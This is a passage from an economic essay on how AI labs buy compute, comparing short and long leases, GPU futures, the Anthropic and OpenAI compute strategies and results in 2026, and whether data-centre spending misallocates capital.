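A short lease avoids the problem, but CoreWeave's leases of three to six months cost about three times as much per year as Nscale's five-year contracts. If the short-term price stays the same, renewing short leases is cheaper for a lab that turns out to need the compute for less than about 20 months. A lab that expects AGI within two years and wants to keep the compute afterwards should prefer the long lease, provided it can keep up the payments if it is wrong.

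### Compute futures

Futures could let people bet on the price of compute without buying chips. A future is a contract to trade at a fixed price on a later date, though in many markets the two sides settle the price difference in cash instead. In August 2026, CME Group (2026), which runs the largest American futures exchanges, announced contracts based on the rental prices of the H100 and B200 chips. Each would cover 730 hours on one chip, about a month, and traders could buy them up to 36 months ahead, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*.

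A lab that had leased too many H100s could sell futures on their rental price at $2.74 an hour. If the price then fell to $1.50, the lab would collect about $900 per contract, offsetting the lower rent from subletting the chip. Insuring 100,000 chips for a year would take 1.2 million contracts, one per chip per month.

Somebody who expects AGI soon could do the reverse and buy futures. If AGI pushed the rent to $28.50, each contract would pay about $18,800, and the buyer would not have to find a building or a power supply. This would be a much more direct bet on Patel's argument than stockpiling chips. But the buyer might need cash to cover losses before the rent rose, and the sellers would have to be able to pay after a tenfold increase.

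Futures protect a company against changes in the market price of compute, but not against losing its own customers. If one lab's revenue disappoints while rents stay high, its futures pay nothing, but it can sublet its compute at a good price. If AGI is late and rents fall everywhere, futures pay but subletting works worst, so the two hedges complement each other. However, contracts that stop at 36 months would cover only part of a five-year lease. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* notes that a hedge can also fall short if the index does not track the capacity a customer actually uses.

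American regulators have moved slowly. In August, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). The agency worried that companies negotiate most compute prices privately, that a few large companies may be able to move those prices, and that compute might not be standardized enough to trade like oil.

CME had hoped to launch its GPU futures on October 5, but *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell) reported that approval would not come in time. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained that the prediction market Kalshi already offered something similar (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures*). In late October he still hoped for approval "sooner rather than later" (Basar, 2026, *CME on Track for Record Year*). In December, *Perpetuals.com and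 Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026) announced quarterly contracts for a trading venue in the European Union.

Amodei was probably right that no hedge would save him if he placed the order in his example, even in a mature market. The CFTC cites an estimate by Federico Bandi that all the AI compute installed by the end of 2025 provides services worth $430 billion to $1.3 trillion a year. To insure a $1 trillion yearly bill, a lab would need somebody to take on a risk about as large as the whole compute market. A lab with a bill of a few billion dollars could insure a good part of it if the contracts existed.

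### When AGI exists but nobody can buy it

A lab might also be unable to sell a very capable model that customers are eager to pay for. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming Astra model had "critical" cyberattack abilities. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

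At the end of September, OpenAI shelved a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The model could do more complex tasks with less human help (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*), an ability that should make compute more valuable.

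The delay was short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and its chips stayed in use because it could keep selling older models. But even a short delay can leave a company far behind if its plans depend on very fast growth. If revenue is meant to grow tenfold in a year, a three-month halt in growth leaves it 44 percent below plan, or at $560 billion if the company expected $1 trillion.

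More capable models can do more harm, so they are also more likely to fail such tests or worry a government. The risk of a blocked release may therefore be greatest when a lab nears AGI, just as its largest compute contracts begin.

Governments could also cause delays. In a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed that a lab should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wanted governments to be able to block risky training. For a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute, 60 to 90 days of compute costs $16 billion to $25 billion, but the lab would lose less than that because it could still use the compute for other work.

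Such a wait would weaken Patel's fallback plan, because AI research is the use that Amodei's rule would delay. OpenAI's pause in August had already restricted some internal work, though no law required it.

How much a lab loses by holding back a model depends on whether its competitors must do the same. If only one lab has to wait, demand for compute elsewhere stays strong, and the lab can rent out what it doesn't need. If a law makes every leading lab wait at the same time, they will all have spare compute and rents will probably fall. A lab ordering compute for 2028 can't know which rules will apply by then. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow.

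## Buying because rivals buy, and how two labs fared

Customers choose between labs, so a lab's demand depends partly on how much compute its rivals have bought. The newsvendor rule leaves this out because it treats demand as something a lab can only forecast. Competition can therefore justify a purchase that would lose money for a company without rivals.

Part of the reason is that the supply of compute is nearly fixed in the short run. Suppose two labs have 5 gigawatts each and one more gigawatt is for sale. A lab that buys it has 20 percent more compute than its rival. If the lab holds back and the rival buys, the lab has 17 percent less.

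Having less compute matters if it leads to a worse model. In the February interview, Dwarkesh Patel said a lab's profit margin depends on how good the best alternative is, so a lab that stopped training new models would earn money for about two months and then lose its advantage. The lab might also find it hard to recover. In his July post, Patel argued that if compute costs 15 times as much by 2028, a company with no revenue will struggle to outbid the leading labs for it.

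Anthropic told investors something similar when it filed to go public in October. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

### Pichai and Zuckerberg on investing too little

The chief executives of Google and Meta have both said they would rather build too much than too little. During Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (July 23, 2024), an analyst asked Sundar Pichai whether the large cloud companies might have overbuilt by 2025. Pichai answered that for Google, "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting." He said that if Google did build too much, its other businesses could use the equipment, which would last a long time.

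*It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg called a collapse "definitely a possibility" but thought misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" was a smaller danger than moving too slowly. He argued that a company that plans for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, in five years when it is possible in three would be badly placed for what he expects to be the most important technology in history.

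He turned this into a plan on October 29, 2025, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). Meta would "aggressively front-load building capacity" to be ready for the most optimistic timelines. If superintelligence took longer, it would use the extra compute for its advertising and social media business. In the worst case, it would build more slowly for a while, until it needed the capacity it already had.

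Whether this is a good bet depends on how likely superintelligence is to come early and how much being unprepared would cost Meta. Zuckerberg gave neither number. Suppose Meta wastes $200 billion if superintelligence comes late. With a 10 percent chance that it comes early, building for the early date is worthwhile only if being unprepared would cost Meta more than $1.8 trillion. With a 30 percent chance, the threshold is about $470 billion. Meta can use much of the compute anyway, so the real waste would probably be smaller, which would lower both thresholds.

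Pichai specified that he was talking about Google. A company with large profits can survive a mistake of this size, and Meta's operating profit was $20.5 billion in the quarter Zuckerberg was reporting on. Zuckerberg told the podcast that Meta's survival did not depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depended on being able to keep raising money.

The analyst's worry was reasonable, since H100 rental prices fell until late 2025. But Google was later short of chips for 2026 and could get only a little more from TSMC. Pichai was therefore right, at least over two years, that buying too little would hurt Google more than buying too much.

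### How two companies can both buy too much

A purchase can make sense for each company and still leave all of them worse off. Suppose two labs compete for a market worth $200 billion in profit before compute costs. Each can place a normal order for $40 billion or a large one for $80 billion. They split the market evenly if their orders are equal, and otherwise the lab that orders more gets 80 percent. The table shows their profits after paying for compute, in billions of dollars.

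| | Lab B places a normal order | Lab B places a large order |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A places a normal order | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 0, B earns 80 |
| Lab A places a large order | A earns 80, B earns 0 | A earns 20, B earns 20 |

A earns $20 billion more by placing the large order whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both place large orders and earn $20 billion each, when they could have earned $60 billion each with normal orders. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The dilemma is more dangerous if the labs have to order before they know how big the market is. If the market turns out to be half as big, two labs with large orders lose $30 billion each, while two with normal orders still make $10 billion each.

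This result depends on how much business the extra compute wins. In the table, a lab that doubles its order takes $60 billion of profit from its rival and pays $40 billion more for compute. If it took less than $40 billion, neither lab would want to place the large order.

The outcome also depends on whether extra compute makes the whole market bigger. If two large orders increased the market from $200 billion to $280 billion, each lab would again earn $60 billion. If the market grew beyond that, both would be better off than with normal orders. During the 2026 shortage, labs had paying customers waiting, so much of the extra compute probably brought in new business. Rivalry is more wasteful when labs are mainly competing for the same customers.

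### Amodei's case against matching every rival

Amodei saw too little benefit in matching a competitor's $1 trillion a year of compute. He thinks returns to training compute are roughly logarithmic, meaning each tenfold increase improves a model by about the same amount.

Going from $30 billion to $300 billion of training compute is one such step. Going from $300 billion to $1 trillion costs another $700 billion but is only about half a step, so each additional dollar buys about a fifth as much improvement as in the first step. In Amodei's own example, a lab with $100 billion of compute considers using 70 percent of it for training instead of 50 percent. That would increase training compute 1.4-fold, which is about 15 percent of a step, and he thought the $20 billion might do more good if spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

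Chinese labs provide some evidence for this. Dylan Patel said in August that most of the leading Chinese labs have at most 100 to 200 megawatts of compute, while Anthropic will have more than 5,000 by the end of 2026. Yet the models the Chinese labs release don't seem far behind. He also said that the main training run for Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models, used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Most of a lab's research compute is used to try out ideas.

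But a small advantage in quality can be worth a lot of money. If most customers want the best programming model and there are two to choose from, the slightly better one may get most of the business. A lab can therefore use logarithmic returns to estimate how much better its model will be, but not how many customers it will gain, and the payoff table depends on that number.

Amodei's other argument was that a lab doesn't have to win the whole market. He expects three or four labs to survive, as in cloud computing, because newcomers would need enormous amounts of money and expertise. He also thinks AI models differ from each other more than cloud services do, so customers will not all choose the same one.

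He compared this to a Cournot equilibrium, in which a few companies each decide how much to produce, given what the others produce. In the simplest textbook version, three equal companies together produce 50 percent more than a monopolist would and earn three quarters of its profit. They build more than would be best for them as a group, but they still make money. If the smaller lab in the payoff table kept 40 percent of the market instead of 20, a large order would win only $20 billion from it and would not be worth placing.

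Dwarkesh Patel objected that there were already three leading labs and none was making a profit. Amodei replied that individual models were profitable. In his simplified example, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and earns $4 billion. The lab still loses money because it is spending $10 billion on the next model. He expects this to change when training budgets stop growing so quickly, which they eventually must because the economy can't grow threefold a year.

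This is plausible in the long run, but it does not help a lab decide what to do while budgets are still rising. A lab that stops increasing its training budget before its rivals do may not be among the three or four that survive.

### The cautious lab and the bold one

Anthropic and OpenAI made different choices about compute in 2025, which partly tests these arguments. OpenAI announced partnerships for more than 30 gigawatts that year, while Anthropic reportedly planned for at least 10 over the next few years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks they're taking"*. Their working data centers differed less in capacity. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI memo that estimated Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9.

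In the March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel said that for about four months suppliers had refused to sign with OpenAI because it didn't have the money. Shares in Oracle and CoreWeave, which were building data centers for OpenAI, fell sharply in late 2025. Then OpenAI raised $110 billion, and suppliers were happy to deal with it again.

Anthropic, by contrast, ordered far too little compute. Its yearly revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and was reportedly close to $45 billion by May. Dylan Patel calculated in March that if the rate kept rising by $6 billion a month, Anthropic would need about 4 more gigawatts of compute by the end of the year just to serve its customers.

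Anthropic therefore had to buy late. It turned to smaller cloud companies it would previously have avoided, took over chips when other customers' contracts ended, and let Amazon, Google and Microsoft run its models on their own machines in return for a share of the revenue. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that buying this way cost around 50 percent more. Even so, Dylan Patel expected Anthropic to finish 2026 with 5 or 6 gigawatts, far more than it had planned, and OpenAI to have only slightly more. If he is right, Anthropic's caution led to higher costs and several months of tight supply, but did not leave it with much less compute than OpenAI.

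The best-documented late purchase is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing, which lists the price as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic would pay about $45 billion over the full term, but at any moment it is committed to only about three months, or $3.75 billion. A company worried about bankruptcy should value the freedom to leave, but SpaceX could also end the agreement and take the compute back when Anthropic most needs it.

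### What the late purchases cost

Anthropic's updated filing in November 2026 gives some idea of the damage. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier. But the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed this mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals.

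The loss makes the problem look worse than it was, because Anthropic's costs included $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which leaves out those charges and stock-based pay, fell from 19 percent to 15 percent, largely because of the expensive compute. On $17 billion of revenue, that drop is about $680 million.

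That is a lot of money, but it is modest compared with the commitment Anthropic avoided a year earlier. Suppose it had signed five-year contracts in 2025 for two more gigawatts, at $12 billion per gigawatt a year. It would have owed $120 billion when its revenue was under $10 billion a year. If the customers had not come and it could have resold the compute for only half the price, it would have lost $60 billion.

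The $680 million leaves out sales that Anthropic missed because it lacked compute, which could easily be the larger cost. It also leaves out delayed research. Nobody outside the company can estimate either from the published figures.

OpenAI's results were worse, even though it had secured compute earlier. Its revenue growth slowed to 18 percent in the second quarter, and by August Anthropic's yearly revenue rate was more than 50 percent higher than OpenAI's, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026). OpenAI's revenue then rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the third quarter, thanks to newer models and business products, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

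However, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, adds that in October the company reported a yearly revenue rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Dylan Patel had said in August that OpenAI might start making a profit in the third quarter.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
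|---|---|---|
| Power at the end of 2025 | 1.4 gigawatts | 1.9 gigawatts |
| Power expected at the end of 2026 | 5 to 6 gigawatts | Slightly more than Anthropic |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, same quarter | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |

The companies may adjust their results differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. OpenAI's loss still fell relative to its revenue. Its adjusted operating margin improved from −150 percent to −109 percent, according to 商傳媒's *OpenAI 單季營收衝上百億美元 營業虧損擴大至 109 億* (2026), which also reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 trillion in its latest funding round. OpenAI has postponed going public until 2027.

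### Who was right

In hindsight, Anthropic was too cautious about buying compute, and this hurt it in 2026. Amodei had declined to buy enough for another year of tenfold growth, but revenue in the third quarter was 12 times what it had been a year before.

But the extra compute was worth having because programmers and businesses were paying for existing models, the coding agents of 2026. Somebody who had correctly predicted Anthropic's sales would have bought more compute even with no opinion about AGI, while somebody who expected AGI in 2028 but had underestimated those sales might not have. The case is therefore much better evidence of what a lab loses by underestimating next year's sales than of anything about short timelines.

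OpenAI's experience does not show that the bolder strategy was wise either. Having more compute did not give it more revenue than Anthropic, whose models were more popular with businesses. Its contracts worked out because investors gave it $110 billion after suppliers had begun to turn it away. If the investors had waited another six months, the same contracts might have ruined it, and we can't judge from one favorable result how likely that was. The startups that reserved H100s in 2023 made a similar bet on a smaller scale, and many had to resell their hours at a loss.

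The two labs' strategies are also more alike now. Anthropic's filing shows $895.4 billion of spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Anthropic is also setting up its own data centers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). It expects this long-term capacity to replace its short-term compute at a lower cost.

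Only $70 billion of the commitments falls due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). That is close to Anthropic's annual revenue of $68 billion at its third-quarter rate, and the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The later payments are more dangerous, because if the remaining $825 billion falls due evenly over the next five years, Anthropic will owe $165 billion a year, almost two and a half times its current annual revenue.

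Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, after growing 144 percent in the second. Even at the slower rate, it would reach about $320 billion a year by the autumn of 2027, which would easily cover the compute bill. But Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its contracts with suppliers don't allow it to do the same. Amodei's warning about being a year off in his forecast now applies to his own company far more than it did in February.

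### Two labs with most of the new compute

Dylan Patel thinks Anthropic and OpenAI will soon dominate the market for compute. In August he estimated that they were taking about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40 to 50 percent in 2027, based on contracts they had already signed. To reach a combined 100 gigawatts by the end of 2028, they would need 70 to 80 percent of the compute added worldwide that year. He expects them to keep gaining because they earn more from each megawatt than anyone else, so they can outbid other buyers.

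Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the world had roughly 20 gigawatts of AI compute at the end of 2025. If it adds 30, 50 and 70 gigawatts over the next three years and the labs take the middle of Patel's ranges, they will have about 87 of the world's 170 gigawatts, or about half, at the end of 2028. Their share of actual computing would be larger, because more of their chips would be new.

Epoch AI reached the same conclusion in May but projected a more gradual change. It estimated that the two labs had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five.

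The labs would have difficulty paying for it. Patel expects such a large share to require $25 million to $50 million per megawatt. At that price, three quarters of 70 gigawatts would cost the labs $1.3 trillion to $2.6 trillion a year, on top of what they pay for the compute they already rent. Their combined revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $27 billion, or $108 billion a year, so it would have to grow at least twelvefold in about two years to cover the new compute alone. Anthropic has grown that fast before, but from a much smaller base.

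Patel himself noted that Google, Meta and Amazon may not want to sell that much of their compute to competitors. He also noted that regulation or safety concerns may keep the labs from releasing their best models, which would reduce what they can earn per megawatt and therefore what they can bid. In May, Epoch AI described OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 as "low double-digit" gigawatts, whereas Patel's shares imply about 17 for each lab.

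If the forecast is right, the race will get harder to leave. While the two labs use a small share of the world's compute, both can grow by taking capacity from everyone else. Once they have most of it, each can grow faster than total supply only by taking compute from the other. Epoch AI calculates that for the labs to keep quadrupling their compute after that, the whole industry's capex would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

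Companies that are not leading the race would have two reasons to buy compute early. They could secure it for their own models before the leaders outbid them, and they could rent it to the leaders if their own models failed. Patel sees Meta and SpaceX doing this, and considers them the only plausible candidates for third place. But a company renting out compute this way would depend heavily on two customers. If both labs needed less than they expected in the same year, nobody else could afford the prices they had been paying.

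## Whether the buildout wastes capital

If companies buy compute mainly to keep up with each other, the economy may end up with too much of it. Economists say capital is misallocated when it earns society less in its present use than it would earn elsewhere. Suppose $100 spent on a data center produces services worth $90, while the same money spent on a warehouse would have produced $110. Choosing the data center leaves society $20 worse off, regardless of who owns it.

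A data center can lose money for its owner without wasting capital. If the owner loses $20 but customers get services worth $50 more than they paid, society gains $30. A profitable data center can also waste capital if it takes all its business from an older one that worked just as well.

A fall in share prices does not itself waste capital. If Nvidia's shares fall 9 percent in a day, the same chips are still running the next morning. The fall may mean that investors have noticed a mistake, but the mistake happened earlier, when somebody ordered the chips.

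### The revenue that chips have to earn

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, puts American spending on data centers and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, or about 2.5 percent of GDP. Take a round $800 billion, and suppose it all goes on chips that last five years and investors want a return of 8 percent a year. Each year the chips then have to earn:

$800 billion × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08<sup>−5</sup>) ≈ $200 billion

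That figure excludes power and staff. The H100 in the earlier example cost $50,000 to buy and $3,000 a year to run. At the same ratio, $800 billion of chips would cost $48 billion a year to run. If the chips lasted only three years, the $200 billion would rise to $310 billion.

The $200 billion pays for only one year's purchases. If companies keep spending $800 billion every year, they will eventually own five years' worth of chips and need about $1.24 trillion a year, including running costs. That is 2.5 percent of global wages.

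Adding up companies' AI sales can overstate how much AI currently earns. If a customer pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of it for compute, and Amazon pays Nvidia $40 of that for chips, the three companies report $200 of sales in total, but only the customer's $100 came from someone who wanted to use AI. In *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)*, Zitron (2026) links to his own analysis of Microsoft's disclosures, in which he attributes around 70 percent of its AI revenue in the last financial year to OpenAI. Adding Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI's would therefore count a lot of money twice.

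The safest starting point is what customers pay Anthropic and OpenAI, which together came to $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) gives figures for capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022, before the boom, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, and had forecast about $755 billion for 2026. If everything above the 2022 level went to AI, the total for 2024 through 2026 is $897 billion, which would require about $280 billion a year in revenue on the same assumptions.

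The labs' revenue covers less than 40 percent of that, and they also have to pay their researchers out of it. But some of the equipment bought in 2026 is not running yet, and much AI income never passes through a lab. For example, Meta uses its chips to sell more advertising, and cloud companies rent chips to banks. Nobody publishes a reliable total for such income, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

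By a measure critics often use, AI's revenue shortfall has been shrinking. The essay *The AI Bubble* cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI needs $650 billion in annual revenue to give a 10 percent return, which is 26 times the actual revenue of $25 billion that the essay reports. With revenue at $108 billion, the gap is sixfold, though companies have also raised their spending plans.

The two labs' combined revenue grew by nearly half between the second quarter and the third. At that rate, it would pass $1.24 trillion a year in less than two years. At half that rate, it would take almost three years. At 10 percent a quarter, it would take more than six, and by then the chips bought in 2026 would have reached the end of their five-year life. So whether the chips pay for themselves depends far more on how quickly sales growth slows than on the size of the gap today.

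### What the spending presupposes

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, of the investment firm Point72, asked how productive AI would have to become for companies' investment to make sense, rather than trying to forecast what AI will do.

They start with the $155 billion of capex in 2022 and assume it only replaced equipment that wore out. If a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, the five companies had about $620 billion of it. The Wachters expect the companies to invest $2,452 billion from 2024 through 2027, including an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. If the companies use this money to multiply their equipment by *m* and keep it in working order:

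$2,452 billion = $620 billion × (0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 0.75*m*)

The 0.25 is for replacing what wears out in the first year, *m* − 1 is for the expansion, and 0.75*m* is for replacing what wears out of the larger stock over the next three years. This gives an *m* of about 2.7.

In the Wachters' model, the best amount of equipment to own rises in proportion to productivity, so multiplying it by 2.7 is worthwhile only if productivity in the AI sector also rises 2.7-fold. That rise would increase the sector's output from about $870 billion a year to $2.34 trillion and make the economy about 5 percent larger by 2030. The required rise does not depend on the return investors want, because the Wachters assume the same return before and after the boom. The Knowledge at Wharton article *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) warns that if productivity falls short,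 the spending could be history's largest misallocation of capital.

The 2027 figure is the weakest input because none of the companies had issued formal guidance for that year. If they spent no more in 2027 than in 2026, the required increase would be about 2.4-fold. The Wachters base Amazon's share of the 2027 figure partly on commitments involving OpenAI and Anthropic, so the calculation already includes some of the labs' optimism. The required increase in productivity also varies widely by company. Amazon needs a twofold increase, while Oracle, which started small, needs a sixfold one.

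The Wachters then add the possibility of further jumps of the same size in 2029 and 2030.

| Further jumps by 2030 | Assumed probability | Total addition to GDP | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | 5 percent | 8 percent |
| One | 50 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent |
| Two | 25 percent | 58 percent | 39 percent |

These probabilities are an assumption, not a finding. The Wachters gave each year even odds of a jump because that represents the greatest uncertainty.

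The 2.7-fold increase is what managers must expect if they are investing sensibly, and it is not evidence that AI will become that productive. The Wachters point out that managers may be as wrong as the telecom companies of the 1990s were, or that each may be counting on a market share that they can't all have. Anyone who agrees with Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by less than 1 percent over ten years should conclude that much of the buildout is a waste.

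But the buildout can pay off without AGI, even if AI turns out to be only a very good business tool. The Wachters interpret Amodei's "country of geniuses" as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year. Together they would add $52 trillion a year, 22 times the output that the whole AI sector needs by 2027.

### Profits and productivity so far

Critics can point out that few companies buying AI have gained much from it. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 percent of companies reported that AI had at least some effect on their operating profit, the same share as before. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that most companies use AI lightly or not at all and that its effect on national productivity appears small. They think the recent pickup in productivity probably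 has older causes. Furman believes there are some gains but calls the signs "debatable and not large."

Executives' reports are more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives and found productivity gains that the executives expected to grow during 2026. Such reports may overstate the gains. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, financial executives report an average gain of 3 percent, but the gain implied by their companies' revenue is 1.8 percent, and zero at the median company.

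McKinsey's number is weaker evidence of waste than it looks, because it measures how many companies are earning money from AI, not how much they earn. The same 37 percent could be earning far more from it than a year ago. In July Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that perhaps 10 percent of companies have worked out how to use AI and gained a lot from it. He said most of the others have hardly started, and some have become less productive because they are paying people to experiment. He guessed that AI had added about 0.5 percent to American productivity since 2019. In an economy of about $33 trillion, that is worth roughly $165 billion a year, more than the labs' customers pay them.

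The usual reply to the critics is that new technologies take time to raise productivity. Rinehart (2026) gave a Senate committee the example of electricity. Factories had arranged their machines around one large engine that drove them through belts. Electric power made a better layout possible, but manufacturers had to redesign their factories to benefit, and the gains did not arrive until after 1914–17. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) says that heavy investment in such technologies typically comes before measurable productivity gains. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because measured productivity can fall while companies reorganize, then rise.

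*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson thinks America is already on the rising part of the curve, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. The Fed staff's explanation of the same pickup counts against this view, as does a calculation by Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD. He told Yicai that the growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from using workers and equipment more efficiently, and that efficiency has fallen in 2026.

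The electricity example also partly supports the critics. An investor in power stations could tolerate a lag of 15 or 20 years, but a chip bought in 2026 would be scrapped long before then. So even if long lags can justify investing in AI eventually, they may not justify this year's purchases.

Furman expects a shorter one. His favored forecast is that American productivity growth will rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent. One extra point a year for five years would make the economy about 5 percent larger, which is roughly what the Wachters' calculation requires. Critics who quote him on how little AI has done so far should also mention that his forecast would largely justify the spending.

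### What the spending displaces

Furman's best-known estimate is that the buildout has raised American GDP by only about 0.3 percent. This has little to do with whether the money is well spent. He used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate how much demand the buildout creates in the United States, and assumed that 75 percent of the extra investment is imported. Buying a server from Taiwan adds nothing to American GDP that quarter, and he left the server's future output out of the simulation.

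Even that small figure is disputed. Columbia Business School quotes Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, as saying that without data centers "we'd basically be in a recession right now." Furman's estimate is lower partly because his simulation allows for imports and the Fed's response to extra demand.

His figures for other kinds of investment are better evidence of possible misallocation. Private investment excluding data centers, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, a drop of about $230 billion a year. Over the past year, cost-adjusted construction spending fell by 22 percent for factories and by 13 percent each for offices and warehouses. Menzie Chinn also finds a split in Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026), with AI-related investment still growing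 despite high interest rates and other business investment below its recent peak.

Brainard (2025), a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, explains that AI companies' demand for capital could push up the cost of borrowing and lead businesses with less exciting prospects to cancel their projects. Higher prices can also lead businesses to cancel projects. The New York Fed (2026) reports that AI demand has been raising costs for two years and that consumers are now paying more for electronics as a result.

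AI is probably not responsible for the whole $230 billion, because interest rates have risen for other reasons too. Losing a warehouse is a waste only if the warehouse would have been worth more than the data center, which the construction figures don't measure. But they do show that the buildout has a cost beyond what its investors might lose, and a company deciding how much compute to buy has no reason to consider that cost.

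### Debt and circular financing

The hyperscalers once paid for data centers out of their profits, but several of them now spend more than they can afford. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had turned negative by July, according to Yicai. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, imagines a finance chief telling a hyperscaler's boss that the company can't keep buying GPUs at the current pace.

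Zitron describes the boom as hundreds of billions of dollars "invested to make single-digit billions of dollars maybe, some day," in a passage he repeats in *AI Had Better Work Out* (2026). The labs' revenue is now far higher than that, but the figure still overstates their combined profits, because OpenAI's losses far exceed Anthropic's profits.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments above $4 trillion.

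In an off-balance-sheet deal, a hyperscaler might set up a separate company that borrows money and builds a data center. The hyperscaler promises to lease the building or to cover the lenders' losses. The loan does not appear among the hyperscaler's debts, although the hyperscaler may have to pay if things go wrong. Outsiders can't easily tell how many such promises it has made.

Financing is circular when a supplier gives a customer the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it all on the chipmaker's GPUs. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales before anybody outside the two companies has paid for any AI. If the lab later finds paying customers, the arrangement was an ordinary way to finance growth. If it doesn't, the chipmaker loses its investment and a major customer at the same time.

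Cloud companies say their capacity is sold out, which is a good answer to the charge that they are building without customers. But their biggest customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, need outside money or fast growth to pay, so whether the buildout wastes capital depends on whether the labs' own customers will keep spending more.

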